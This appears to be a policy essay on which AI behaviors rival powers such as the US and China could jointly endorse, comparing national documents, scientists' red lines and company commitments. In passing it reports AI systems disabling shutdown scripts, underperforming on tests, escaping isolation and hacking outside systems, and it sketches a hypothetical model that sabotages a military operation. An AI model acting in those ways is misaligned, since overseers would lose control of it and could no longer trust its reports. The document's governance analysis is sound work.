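# AI Behaviors That Rival Powers Can Jointly Endorse

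## What it means for rivals to endorse the same AI behavior

Rival states, above all the United States and China, may still want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to behave in some of the same ways. Neither government gains from an AI system that lies to the officials in charge of it, and each government has reason to fear a foreign system that would help overthrow it. A jointly endorsable behavior is one that each rival accepts both in its own AI systems and in the other's, even if their reasons differ. Governments that trust each other very little could base an agreement on such behaviors.

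In *The importance of AI character*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) illustrate the stakes with two imaginary countries. Country A is six months ahead of country B in AI, and B's leaders see the lead as a threat to their existence. In one version, the countries have no agreed framework for how AI systems should behave. Nobody in B can tell what A's AI would do if ordered to depose B's leaders, so B assumes the worst and threatens to attack A's data centers. In the other version, both countries run their systems under a constitution, a written statement of how an AI should behave, which they negotiated together and can verify. It includes limits on using AI for foreign interference. B's government knows what A's systems will and won't do, and it no longer expects A to depose it.

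A's lead is six months in both versions, and only B's knowledge differs. The example assumes that the two countries managed to negotiate the text and check compliance with it, which is most of the difficulty.

### What sets an AI's conduct

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then training it further on examples and graded exercises, which makes highly graded kinds of output more common. Some companies also describe the behavior they want in a model specification, or constitution, such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

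More controls sit around the trained model. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything. Classifiers are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block some of them. MacAskill and Davidson count all of this as part of an AI's "character", their word for its stable behavioral dispositions, and they also apply the word to a group of AIs that works as a single unit. This breadth matters between states because, if a refusal depends on a classifier, a government that inspected only the weights of its rival's model would miss the classifier, and the operator could switch it off the next day.

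Much of the concern is about agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by running programs, sending messages or operating equipment. An agent's principals are the people or bodies whose instructions it should follow. For a commercial product, these are usually the developer, the business that built a service on the model, and the user. In an army, they would be a chain of command. A model could also have a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to serve someone other than its declared principals.

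Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run these open-weight models without the developer's system prompt or filters, and can retrain them to stop refusing requests. Once a model's weights are public, a government's promise about how it will behave is worth much less, even if the promise is sincere.

### Compromise alignment

Alignment means making an AI's behavior match an intended standard, and people disagree about whose standard it should be. Intent alignment uses the intentions of a particular person or group, while moral alignment uses a particular conception of ethics. MacAskill and Davidson add compromise alignment, which uses a specification that a broad coalition of those with hard power would accept. The coalition's members would actually consent to it ahead of time and, ideally, it would be possible to verify that companies' AIs conform to it. MacAskill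 and Davidson also allow for mixtures of the three.

Two of their other scenarios illustrate the difference. In the first, a general planning a coup tells an AI to build a new regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. If the AI has learned to follow instructions, and no rule forbids it to create lawless systems, it does as he asks. In the second, a company trains a model with exemplary ethics, the military adopts it, and the model sabotages an operation it judges to be unjust. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's model that simply follows instructions replaces it. A model built on compromise would have helped, because rules drawn up with input from both political parties already covered when it would and wouldn't assist. MacAskill and Davidson argue that the choice has large consequences either way, without claiming that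 helping was right.

MacAskill and Davidson argue for compromise because they expect those with power to make demands about AI's behavior once it is strong enough to threaten them. The US government would not want an AI that tries to overthrow it under any circumstances, and China's leaders will not want AI in foreign militaries to assist with attempts to overthrow the Communist Party. In March 2026, MacAskill and Davidson thought that governments did not yet feel such pressures because AI was still far too weak to do these things. If the demands come haphazardly, governments may sideline or seize companies, the people to whom the strongest systems are loyal may attempt a power grab, and countries that are behind may threaten war. Working out the terms of a compromise early would avoid some of this.

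The main objection, which MacAskill and Davidson themselves discuss at some length, is that competition and human orders will override any character chosen for an AI, however carefully. Companies and armies may favor the most helpful model available, with no refusals in military settings. Users who want to grab power can ignore an AI's protests, trick it, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, rewrite the system prompt or retrain the model. On this view, an AI's character has only a slight influence, and human priorities decide everything important, such as how much computing power a company devotes to safety research.

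MacAskill and Davidson concede a good deal of this and give four replies:

- The constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways and all survive in the market. A country with a large lead could afford considerable discretion over how its military AI behaves.
- Some changes cost almost nothing and matter a great deal, above all in rare situations. Constitutional crises do not happen often enough for market pressure to shape what an AI does in one.
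- Early choices influence later ones, through what the public comes to expect, the data that companies collect and the help that one generation of models gives in building the next.
- Some of the pressures are themselves predictable, such as each government's wish not to be overthrown, so people can prepare for them.

The point about rare situations carries over best to rival states, because commercial competition does not shape how an AI responds to something like an order to depose a foreign government. The point about a leader's discretion is weaker here than it looks, because a lead large enough to let a country be generous also lets it drop the rule. As for human instruction, a state that holds its own model's weights can retrain the model whenever it likes. A joint rule about AI behavior therefore has to bind the government as well as the AI, and the rival needs a way to detect when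 the government decides to stop following it.

A related dispute is whether written specifications affect how AI systems behave. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *AI character is a big deal*, one critic argued that the exercises a company chooses for training affect Claude's behavior far more than its constitution does, and that competition largely determines that choice. A co-author replied that Toyota has both documents describing how a car should look and function and factories that weld the parts together. The documents state the target, the factory is the process for reaching it, and if the process misses the target, the fault should be found and fixed. The critic responded that a target tells you little when its link to the process is so loose. Both points are useful to two governments negotiating a target, since they can agree on a text, but B has no reason to rely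 on it until somebody has examined how A's systems behave.

Others doubt that conduct is the right thing to negotiate about. Commenting on another posting of the essay, *AI character is a big deal* (2026), Michael Dickens objected that today's methods of shaping character will not work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which will then control the long-term future regardless of what anyone wrote in a constitution. Davidson replied that the period before superintelligence will influence who controls it and which institutions surround it, and that new methods could still aim at a character people had already agreed on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and halts dangerous advances in capability. Rules of conduct would still be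 useful under such a halt, because the proposal preserves access to current AI applications and the rules could guide how those behave.

### What kind of agreement rivals can reach

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, gave two contrasting answers to the question of how people who disagree about fundamentals can live under common rules. One is a modus vivendi, which he illustrates with a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. The negotiators look for an equilibrium point, where it is public knowledge that neither state would gain by violating the terms. Each state then complies out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties, but remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

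In an overlapping consensus the parties also start from opposed doctrines, but each doctrine supports the common principles for its own moral reasons. A religious believer may accept toleration because of what the faith teaches about free belief, and a secular liberal because of the value of autonomy. Rawls distinguishes the two cases by asking whether a party would still support the principles if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century fail this test. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have ended toleration.

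Rawls designed the idea of an overlapping consensus for citizens of a constitutional democracy, who draw their principles from a shared political culture, and Washington and Beijing share much less of one. He later held in *The Law of Peoples* that peace between states is "at best a modus vivendi", and expected something firmer only among societies whose interests already include respect for one another as equals. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, reads the overlapping consensus as an ideal to strive for or a yardstick for judging existing societies, which is probably its best use here too.

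A truce has its own risks, which are greatest for the weaker party. McKittrick-Sweitzer (2019), in *The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy*, imagines a state called Haplessburg that joins a modus vivendi because it lacks natural resources and wants protection. It grows more dependent each year until it can no longer realistically leave. States that foresee this may go to war early, and stronger states may strike first to stop them. Country B is in a similar position. If a six-month lead in AI can turn into lasting dominance, the balance of power that sustains the truce may disappear just when B needs it most.

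The problem does not affect all behaviors equally. A government wants its own AI to tell its overseers the truth whether it is ahead or behind, so its reasons for keeping that rule at home survive a shift in power. A promise not to use AI against a rival's leadership has no such support, and depends much more on B's ability to detect a breach and respond to it. By Rawls's test the first rule could outlast a change in the balance even though nobody adopted it on moral grounds. (Whether A also wants *B's* systems to be reliable is another matter, because a trustworthy AI makes a more capable opponent.)

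A truce can also grow into sincere agreement. Rawls suggests that toleration began after the Reformation as a reluctant alternative to endless civil war and gained real allegiance over generations. Most people had never worked out how their religion bore on toleration, and if they later noticed a conflict, they could adjust their doctrine. Confidence grew as each side saw the other doing its part. *Introduction* (Sala, 2018) notes that Rawls criticizes the modus vivendi but admits that it may develop into a moral consensus. The difficulty for AI is that Rawls had generations in mind, while country B is worried about the next six months.

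In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people can agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it without addressing fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. This is how judges with different philosophies can decide a case together. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies the idea to AI policy, but to agreement between researchers who worry about near-term harms and those who worry about long-term ones, not between states.

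Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds a second kind of agreement, in which people agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" and leave its application for later. Diplomats often use this kind. Two governments can sign a statement that AI should stay under human control but mean different things by it, and neither government would learn from it what the other's systems will do under orders. A rule that an agent may not give itself access to a computer system its operators have closed to it is narrower, but both sides can tell when an agent has broken it.

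Sunstein's idea concerns how much the parties must agree on, and Rawls's distinction concerns why they keep the agreement, so both can describe the same agreement. Rivals can realistically hope for a modus vivendi made up of incompletely theorized agreements on particular behaviors. An overlapping consensus might develop from it, but drafters should not assume that it will.

### Procedural norms and substantive values

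Rivals can agree more easily on specific rules that don't address what AI is for. A procedural norm governs how an AI acts for whoever directs it, such as reporting its actions truthfully or stopping when told to. A substantive value concerns the ends the AI should serve, such as democracy, social stability or the interests of one nation.

In an appendix to *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson describe a scenario in which country B's government studies the constitution of an AI that country A uses throughout its infrastructure. A company in country A wrote the whole text, which includes principles about supporting democratic institutions and resisting authoritarianism. B concludes that the AI is an instrument of A's ideology, speeds up its own program and presses non-aligned countries to reject A's technology. The problem in the scenario is that these were "visibly one side's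 values", whether or not they were good. If B instead helps draft the constitution and can verify across thousands of test scenarios that the AI doesn't systematically favor A, the same technology becomes a basis for cooperation.

The line between procedural and substantive proposals is disputed, for good reasons. Obedience looks procedural, but it settles a substantive matter in favor of whoever gives the orders, and deciding how obedient an AI should be is a choice of values. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a 2026 interview, MacAskill describes a range from AI as a hammer, a pure extension of its user's will, to AI with goals entirely its own, and places the real debate somewhere in between.

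Non-interference raises the same difficulty. A ban on helping to depose foreign governments mentions no ideology, but it protects every government in power, including those a democrat would be glad to see fall. *The Law of Peoples* lists non-intervention among its basic principles but qualifies it for outlaw states and grave violations of human rights. An American negotiator might want that exception in the rule, while a Chinese negotiator would probably see it as the very danger the rule should prevent.

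Even a norm of honesty can be more than procedural. MacAskill and Davidson's list of possible AI behaviors includes being honest about important ideas when they are socially uncomfortable. A government that censors political discussion would hardly regard that as neutral. It could more easily accept a rule that an agent must not deceive its principals about what it has done. The narrower rule is the better candidate, and Sunstein recommends this kind of narrowing. Rawls similarly advises that, when a deeper commitment is unavoidable, one should assert only what one must, in the least controversial form. So "procedural" is best treated as a matter of degree. A norm is procedural enough for this purpose if each side could accept the other applying it without first settling whose political system is better.

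### The steps of the task

Finding jointly endorsable behaviors, or judging someone else's list of them, involves five steps. The first is to collect candidates, preferably from what each side already says it wants from AI. The second is to test each candidate for mutual interest by asking whether each government would accept the behavior in its rival's systems as well as its own, and whether it would still do so after the balance of power had shifted. The third is to draft the terms, turning a phrase both sides like into a rule whose breach both would recognize. The fourth is to verify compliance without relying on trust. Rawls thought that even among fellow citizens, an agreement on principles was "worthless" unless the parties also agreed on how to assess the evidence. The fifth is for the governments to agree, which includes choosing the form of their commitment and deciding what happens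 when one of them breaks it.

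## Collecting candidate behaviors from what each side already says

The search for candidates can start with documents each country produced for its own purposes, such as regulations, technical standards and company reports on new models. Officials who draft rules for their own industry have little reason to please a foreign government, so these documents are better evidence of what they want from AI than summit speeches. A concern that appears on both sides may point to a behavior both could endorse. Statements signed by Chinese and Western scientists or companies can fill some gaps, though the signatories rarely speak for a state.

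### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison using 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. These include regulations, standards, two proposals by Chinese scholars for an AI law, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The study leaves out international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions because its aim was to learn what each country tells its own people.

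They went through each document line by line and assigned passages to a list of risks and ways of governing AI. They adapted the list from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They then graded each topic by how far the two countries agreed:

- Overlap was strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding of the topic.
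- It was moderate if the two understandings overlapped but also differed in important ways.
- It was weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External auditing; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
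| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilots and testbeds |

A single grade for "dangerous capabilities" can cover a lot of variation, because the category includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, and models that copy themselves or act on their own. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on CBRN weapons. The Chinese documents contained little about persuasion. They expressed some concern about models that replicate or evade human control, but Americans discussed the subject far more.

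The moderate grades for evaluations and auditing also hide differences. Both countries wanted developers to test models before and after release, but American documents put more emphasis on weapons and cyber capabilities, while Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content. American companies had promised the White House they would allow independent testing. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba described using a neutral third party as an option for firms that could not do the testing themselves.

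The entries in the table's top row can't be used directly as candidate behaviors because they are topics. Transparency for users is mostly a company's duty to explain its product. Reliability means that a system performs as required without failing, which each government wants in its own systems but not necessarily in its rival's. The moderate row contains more of the conduct that rivals fear. To turn one of its topics into a candidate behavior, one has to ask what an AI would do, or refrain from doing, if the concern were met. For "dangerous capabilities", it would refuse to help build weapons, and for "model evaluations", it would not deceive the people who test it.

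### How much weight the comparison can bear

Siddiqui and colleagues had two team members grade each case of overlap independently and settle disagreements by discussion. That is a reasonable procedure, but they did not calculate a formal measure of how consistently different researchers coded the same text, so readers can't tell how often a different pair would have graded a topic moderate instead of strong.

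The two sides' quotations also come from different kinds of sources. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations but only 22 of the 189 American ones, and 161 of the American quotations came from the executive branch. Apparent agreement between the two countries is therefore sometimes agreement between the White House and a Chinese company. On the theft of model weights, for example, the American evidence consists of an executive order and commitments that companies made to the White House, while much of the Chinese evidence comes from an industry report and the internet company Tencent.

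The study is also partly out of date. Much of its American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded after Siddiqui and colleagues had finished their analysis. They acknowledge the problem but argue that much of American policy carries over from one administration to the next, including export controls and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. Chinese texts also changed, even during the study. One 2024 version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the mention.

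### What newer documents change

On the American side, the change of administration reduced support for some topics much more than others. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes a Trump administration that treats AI as a race the United States can and should win, and that cares about bias, privacy and misinformation mainly where they affect the race. The administration narrowed federal work on AI safety and standards to cybersecurity and alignment, where a catastrophe could damage national security. Repeating the 2024 exercise today would probably mean downgrading bias and discrimination while leaving dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior where they were. Werbach considers frontier safety, meaning the safety of the most capable models, the one area for cooperation that survived the change of president.

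The American text that would help most is not public. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but would not publish it. Chinese officials and others who haven't seen the framework can't compare its tests with their own.

China has published more, and its newer texts address AI behavior more directly. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, completed the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The government issued it at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as non-binding but useful as a possible preview of Chinese technical standards and perhaps regulations.

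TC260's category of behavior that departs from expectations includes acquiring system permissions and outside resources without authorization, bypassing safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions. TC260 cites industry reports that some models disabled a shutdown script to keep working and that others deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues had found only some evidence of Chinese concern about such conduct. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI found a similar shift in Chinese concern, from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

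Both countries are also worried about the same incidents. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action. TC260 describes models that escaped isolation to improve their test scores and broke into real systems outside. Negotiators could therefore start defining "staying within limits" with cases that both sides already regard as failures.

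Biological weapons have returned to the Chinese discussion after dropping out of the 2024 draft. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology and from loss of control. Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

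Not everything in a safety document is a candidate behavior. TC260, for example, counts foreign export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain, alongside defects and back doors in chips and software. Washington will not accept the inclusion of export controls, which concern trade rather than AI behavior. Whoever compiles the list can leave them out without rejecting the rest of the document.

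### Statements by scientists

Joint statements add to what each side's documents for a domestic audience show about its own concerns, because they contain wording that people from both countries were willing to sign. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue between experts. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page about the group, lists Tsinghua University computer scientist Andrew Yao and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories of the Beijing and Venice statements.

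At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five red lines for AI systems:

- They should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help.
- They should not take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence.
- They should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
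- They should not be able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- They should not be able to mislead their designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able they are to cross the other four lines.

This list is unusually useful because it describes what AI systems do, not only what companies should do. It would still need work before anyone could test a system against it. People will disagree about when an increase in power is "undue". The line on deception is also narrow, since it covers only deception about the other four lines, and only if the AI can deceive consistently. An agent that lied to its operator about having finished a task would not cross it. The candidate "honesty to overseers" therefore goes further than what the scientists signed.

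The group's other statements give a drafter less to use. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarizes the 2023 Oxford statement as a call for global action and the 2024 Venice statement as a claim that AI safety is a "global public good". In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists addressed the risk of misaligned AI, which gives general support to the candidate behaviors on honesty and limits.

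Two other texts from 2025 have a wider range of supporters. Researchers from countries including the United States and China wrote the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They stressed technical red lines and risk thresholds, but the document offers few rules of conduct because it sets priorities for research. In September, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations, with support from more than 200 prominent people. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them.

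eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* names former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece among the signatories. The suggested path begins with nations drafting the lines and may end in a binding treaty. A former minister cannot commit a government, of course, and a call that leaves the drafting to states shows more agreement on the need for red lines than on where to put them.

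### Company commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI among the signatories, but only one Chinese developer, Zhipu. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced these commitments.

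Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because the two are so similar. In both, companies promise to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. In the Seoul text, companies also promise to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese text, by contrast, has more on securing data and infrastructure and a specific line on open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

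Almost all of these commitments concern how companies behave. They give good support to the idea that models should be open to inspection, and some indirect support to the idea that models should refuse to give dangerous help. Going by Singer's account, they don't cover whom a model should be loyal to or what it should do if someone orders it to bring down a government.

The Chinese promises continued in 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the renewed promises put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation, but DeepSeek was conspicuously absent.

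### Promises and practice

Companies on both sides have fallen short of the commitments they signed. Thorbecke reports that Concordia AI looked at ten leading Chinese developers and found that only five had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab is an exception, having published both a plan for reducing risk and the results of its frontier evaluations. CAICT has tested Chinese models and found high risks in some, but ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that most of the published results are anonymous, so foreign readers can't tell which models had those risks.

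For American developers, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. They gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). In a shorter summary, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), they added that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Concordia counted published results, while the institute graded companies' overall practice, so comparing their findings can't show which country keeps its promises better.

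The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, which describe tests and protections that developers intend to adopt as their models improve. That is more than twice as many companies as a year earlier. Yet AI News (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, says the gap between what models can do and how rigorously developers test them for harm has widened.

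None of this proves that companies reject the behaviors themselves. Publishing test results takes time and may embarrass a company with its customers, but a developer usually has its own reasons to want a model that does not deceive it. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating, which suggests that the difficulty may be partly technical. A government could sincerely endorse a behavior that its companies do not yet know how to produce reliably.

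The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. It also notes American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A company's rule about the use of force can evidently disappear within two years, so any candidate behavior on military use needs support from governments.

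### Reading the texts

The same word can describe two different rules. CAICT includes hazardous chemicals in its safety tests, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that it filed them under illegal content, next to gambling and pornography. In Biden's executive order, the concern about chemical weapons was uplift, meaning the ability that an AI adds beyond what a person could already get from sources such as the internet.

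The two rules can give opposite results for the same model. A model that recites a textbook passage about a toxic compound breaks the content rule but provides hardly any uplift. Another could avoid every forbidden term and still help a skilled chemist past the one step they couldn't solve. CAICT later renamed its category "bottom lines" or "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues see increasing convergence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about CBRN misuse at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. A drafter should still ask which rule each side means before recording an agreement.

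The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which can include state security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that dialogue about catastrophic risks is worthwhile but warns against reading too much into a shared vocabulary. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a serious objection to any agreement on "safe AI", but a much weaker one to a rule that an agent must not disable its own shutdown script, because an engineer in either country would recognize the breach.

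The absence of a concern from one side's documents can also mislead. Chinese documents rarely treat persuasion as a dangerous AI capability, but Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilize the public, which may be the same concern under another name.

It also matters whom a signatory represents. Late in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded from official accounts of a Chinese internet conference that experts, not yet top leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. President Xi has since spoken of keeping AI under human control. Chinese companies' promises may be better evidence of the state's position than American companies' promises are, since an American company can sign a statement that its government dislikes. Singer points out that the industry alliance behind the Chinese commitments works under a ministry, and that the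 alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became a basis for later regulation.

### A first list

This material yields seven candidates, with very uneven support. Honesty, limits and weapons help are the best supported, since Chinese official texts and joint statements by scientists both address them. Both governments' interest in testing and the company commitments support inspection. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 the chair of a new Chinese standards group on AI safety also suggested that countries explore recognizing each other's evaluation results. But Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosing information to outsiders, which any inspection would require.

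The case for keeping humans in charge of decisions to use force rests mainly on official statements, above all the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons. The two remaining candidates, on hidden loyalties and the overthrow of governments, come from reasoning about what governments want, because none of the IDAIS red lines mentions either, though TC260 warns that attackers could plant back doors in a model. Both belong on the list even though few people have written them down, because they address the fear of being overthrown that MacAskill and Davidson describe.

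| Candidate | What the AI would do | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to overseers | Not mislead its principals or evaluators about its actions or abilities | TC260 on deceiving evaluators; IDAIS on deception | The scientists' red line covers only deception about their other red lines |
| No hidden loyalties | Serve nobody except its declared principals | TC260 on back doors; each government's fear of subversion | No IDAIS red line on it |
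| Staying within limits | Take no access, resources or powers that its operators have not granted, and stop when told | TC260 on unauthorized permissions; IDAIS on replication and power seeking | "Undue" power has no agreed definition |
| Human decision over force | Leave decisions to use force to a person | The 2024 Biden–Xi understanding | That understanding covers only nuclear weapons |
| Refusal of weapons help | Give no substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks | Siddiqui and colleagues on CBRN weapons; IDAIS | One side may mean forbidden content and the other uplift; both states want cyber capabilities |
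| Refusal of help against governments | Not help anyone overthrow a government, at home or abroad | Each government's interest in its own survival | No IDAIS red line on it; it protects every government in power |
| Openness to inspection | Behave under test as it does in use, while its developer lets others examine it | Siddiqui and colleagues on evaluations and auditing; company commitments | Weak overlap on disclosure; patchy compliance |

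## Testing whether a behavior serves both sides

A government's own documents can show that it wants a behavior from AI systems at home. They rarely show whether it would accept the same behavior in its rival's systems, or whether it would keep a rule once the rival had committed to it. Four questions help to find out, and each needs an answer from both governments:

1. Would each side want this behavior in its own AI whatever the other side does? If so, neither has a reason to cheat.
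2. Would each side want it in the other's AI? At a minimum, each must prefer a world in which both countries' systems behave this way to one in which neither country's do.
3. Would a government gain an advantage by breaking the rule while its rival kept it? If so, somebody has to be able to catch breaches.
4. Does keeping the rule favor the country that is ahead or the one that is behind? A rule can benefit both countries and still fail because it benefits one of them more.

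Governments have sometimes wanted a rival's systems to work well. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give two reasons why this was possible. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

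### Four situations

Scholars of international relations often classify a problem by how each state ranks four outcomes: both keep a rule, neither does, only the state itself does, or only its rival does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) uses these rankings to separate cases where cooperation is difficult from cases where it is unnecessary or impossible. Most cases a drafter will meet fall into one of four situations.

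| Situation | How governments rank the outcomes | Example for AI | What an agreement has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Each prefers to keep the rule whatever its rival does | An AI does not deceive its own overseers | Very little |
| Coordination | Each prefers to follow the same rule as its rival | Civilian agents identify themselves in a common format | Settle on one version |
| Dilemma | Each likes breaking the rule alone best, then both keeping it, then both breaking it, then keeping it alone | An AI does not help to overthrow the other country's government | Catch and answer breaches |
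| Deadlock | At least one prefers that neither keeps the rule | No military use of AI | Nothing, unless the rule changes |

In harmony, a state would rather be the only one keeping the rule than the only one breaking it. For example, a ministry is worse off if its own AI lies to it, whether or not the rival's AI lies too, so it has no reason to cheat on a rule against such lies. An agreement may still be useful for comparing tests or reassuring other countries, but the behavior does not depend on it.

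In a coordination problem, the parties benefit from making the same choice, as with air traffic conventions and product standards. Suppose both countries want civilian AI agents to identify themselves when they contact foreign computer systems. Each country would prefer its own format, but once they had settled on one, a company that switched to another would only make its agents harder to recognize. But an intelligence agency would gain by sending AI agents that didn't identify themselves, so extending the rule to intelligence agencies would turn the coordination problem into a dilemma.

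Oye also describes the stag hunt, which lies between coordination and the dilemma. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but will chase a passing rabbit if he expects the others to leave. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches may be a stag hunt. Neither government is likely to want a machine to decide whether to launch, but either might automate its forces for fear that the other already had. If so, reassuring the other government would help more than threatening it.

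In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to break the rule even when it trusts the other to keep it. Each government would be safest if its rival's AI refused to help depose foreign leaders but its own AI agreed to help. If they face the choice only once, each does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so both break it and end up worse off than if both had kept it.

One unwilling party is enough to cause deadlock. Oye gives the example of a government that believes in self-sufficiency and would rather have both countries close their borders to trade than have both open them, so it has nothing to negotiate with a free trader.

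Oye passes on advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that is useful for judging any list of AI norms. Wagner suggests considering whether states in conflict lacked a common interest (deadlock) before asking why they failed to achieve one, and whether cooperating states had nothing to gain by cheating (harmony) before asking how they overcame the temptation. If Washington and Beijing readily sign a rule, neither may ever have had a reason to break it.

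*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) criticizes this way of sorting problems, partly because most of the work is deciding what each state prefers, and the theory gives no guidance on that. Two analysts can put the same AI behavior in different rows of the table because they disagree about what Beijing wants. They should at least write down the preference ranking they assumed, so that others can dispute it.

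He also objects that almost every agreement involves a coordination problem followed by a dilemma, because states first have to bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it. Both governments might prefer any rule against overthrowing governments to no rule, but disagree about whether it should cover aid to an opposition party or an exile group.

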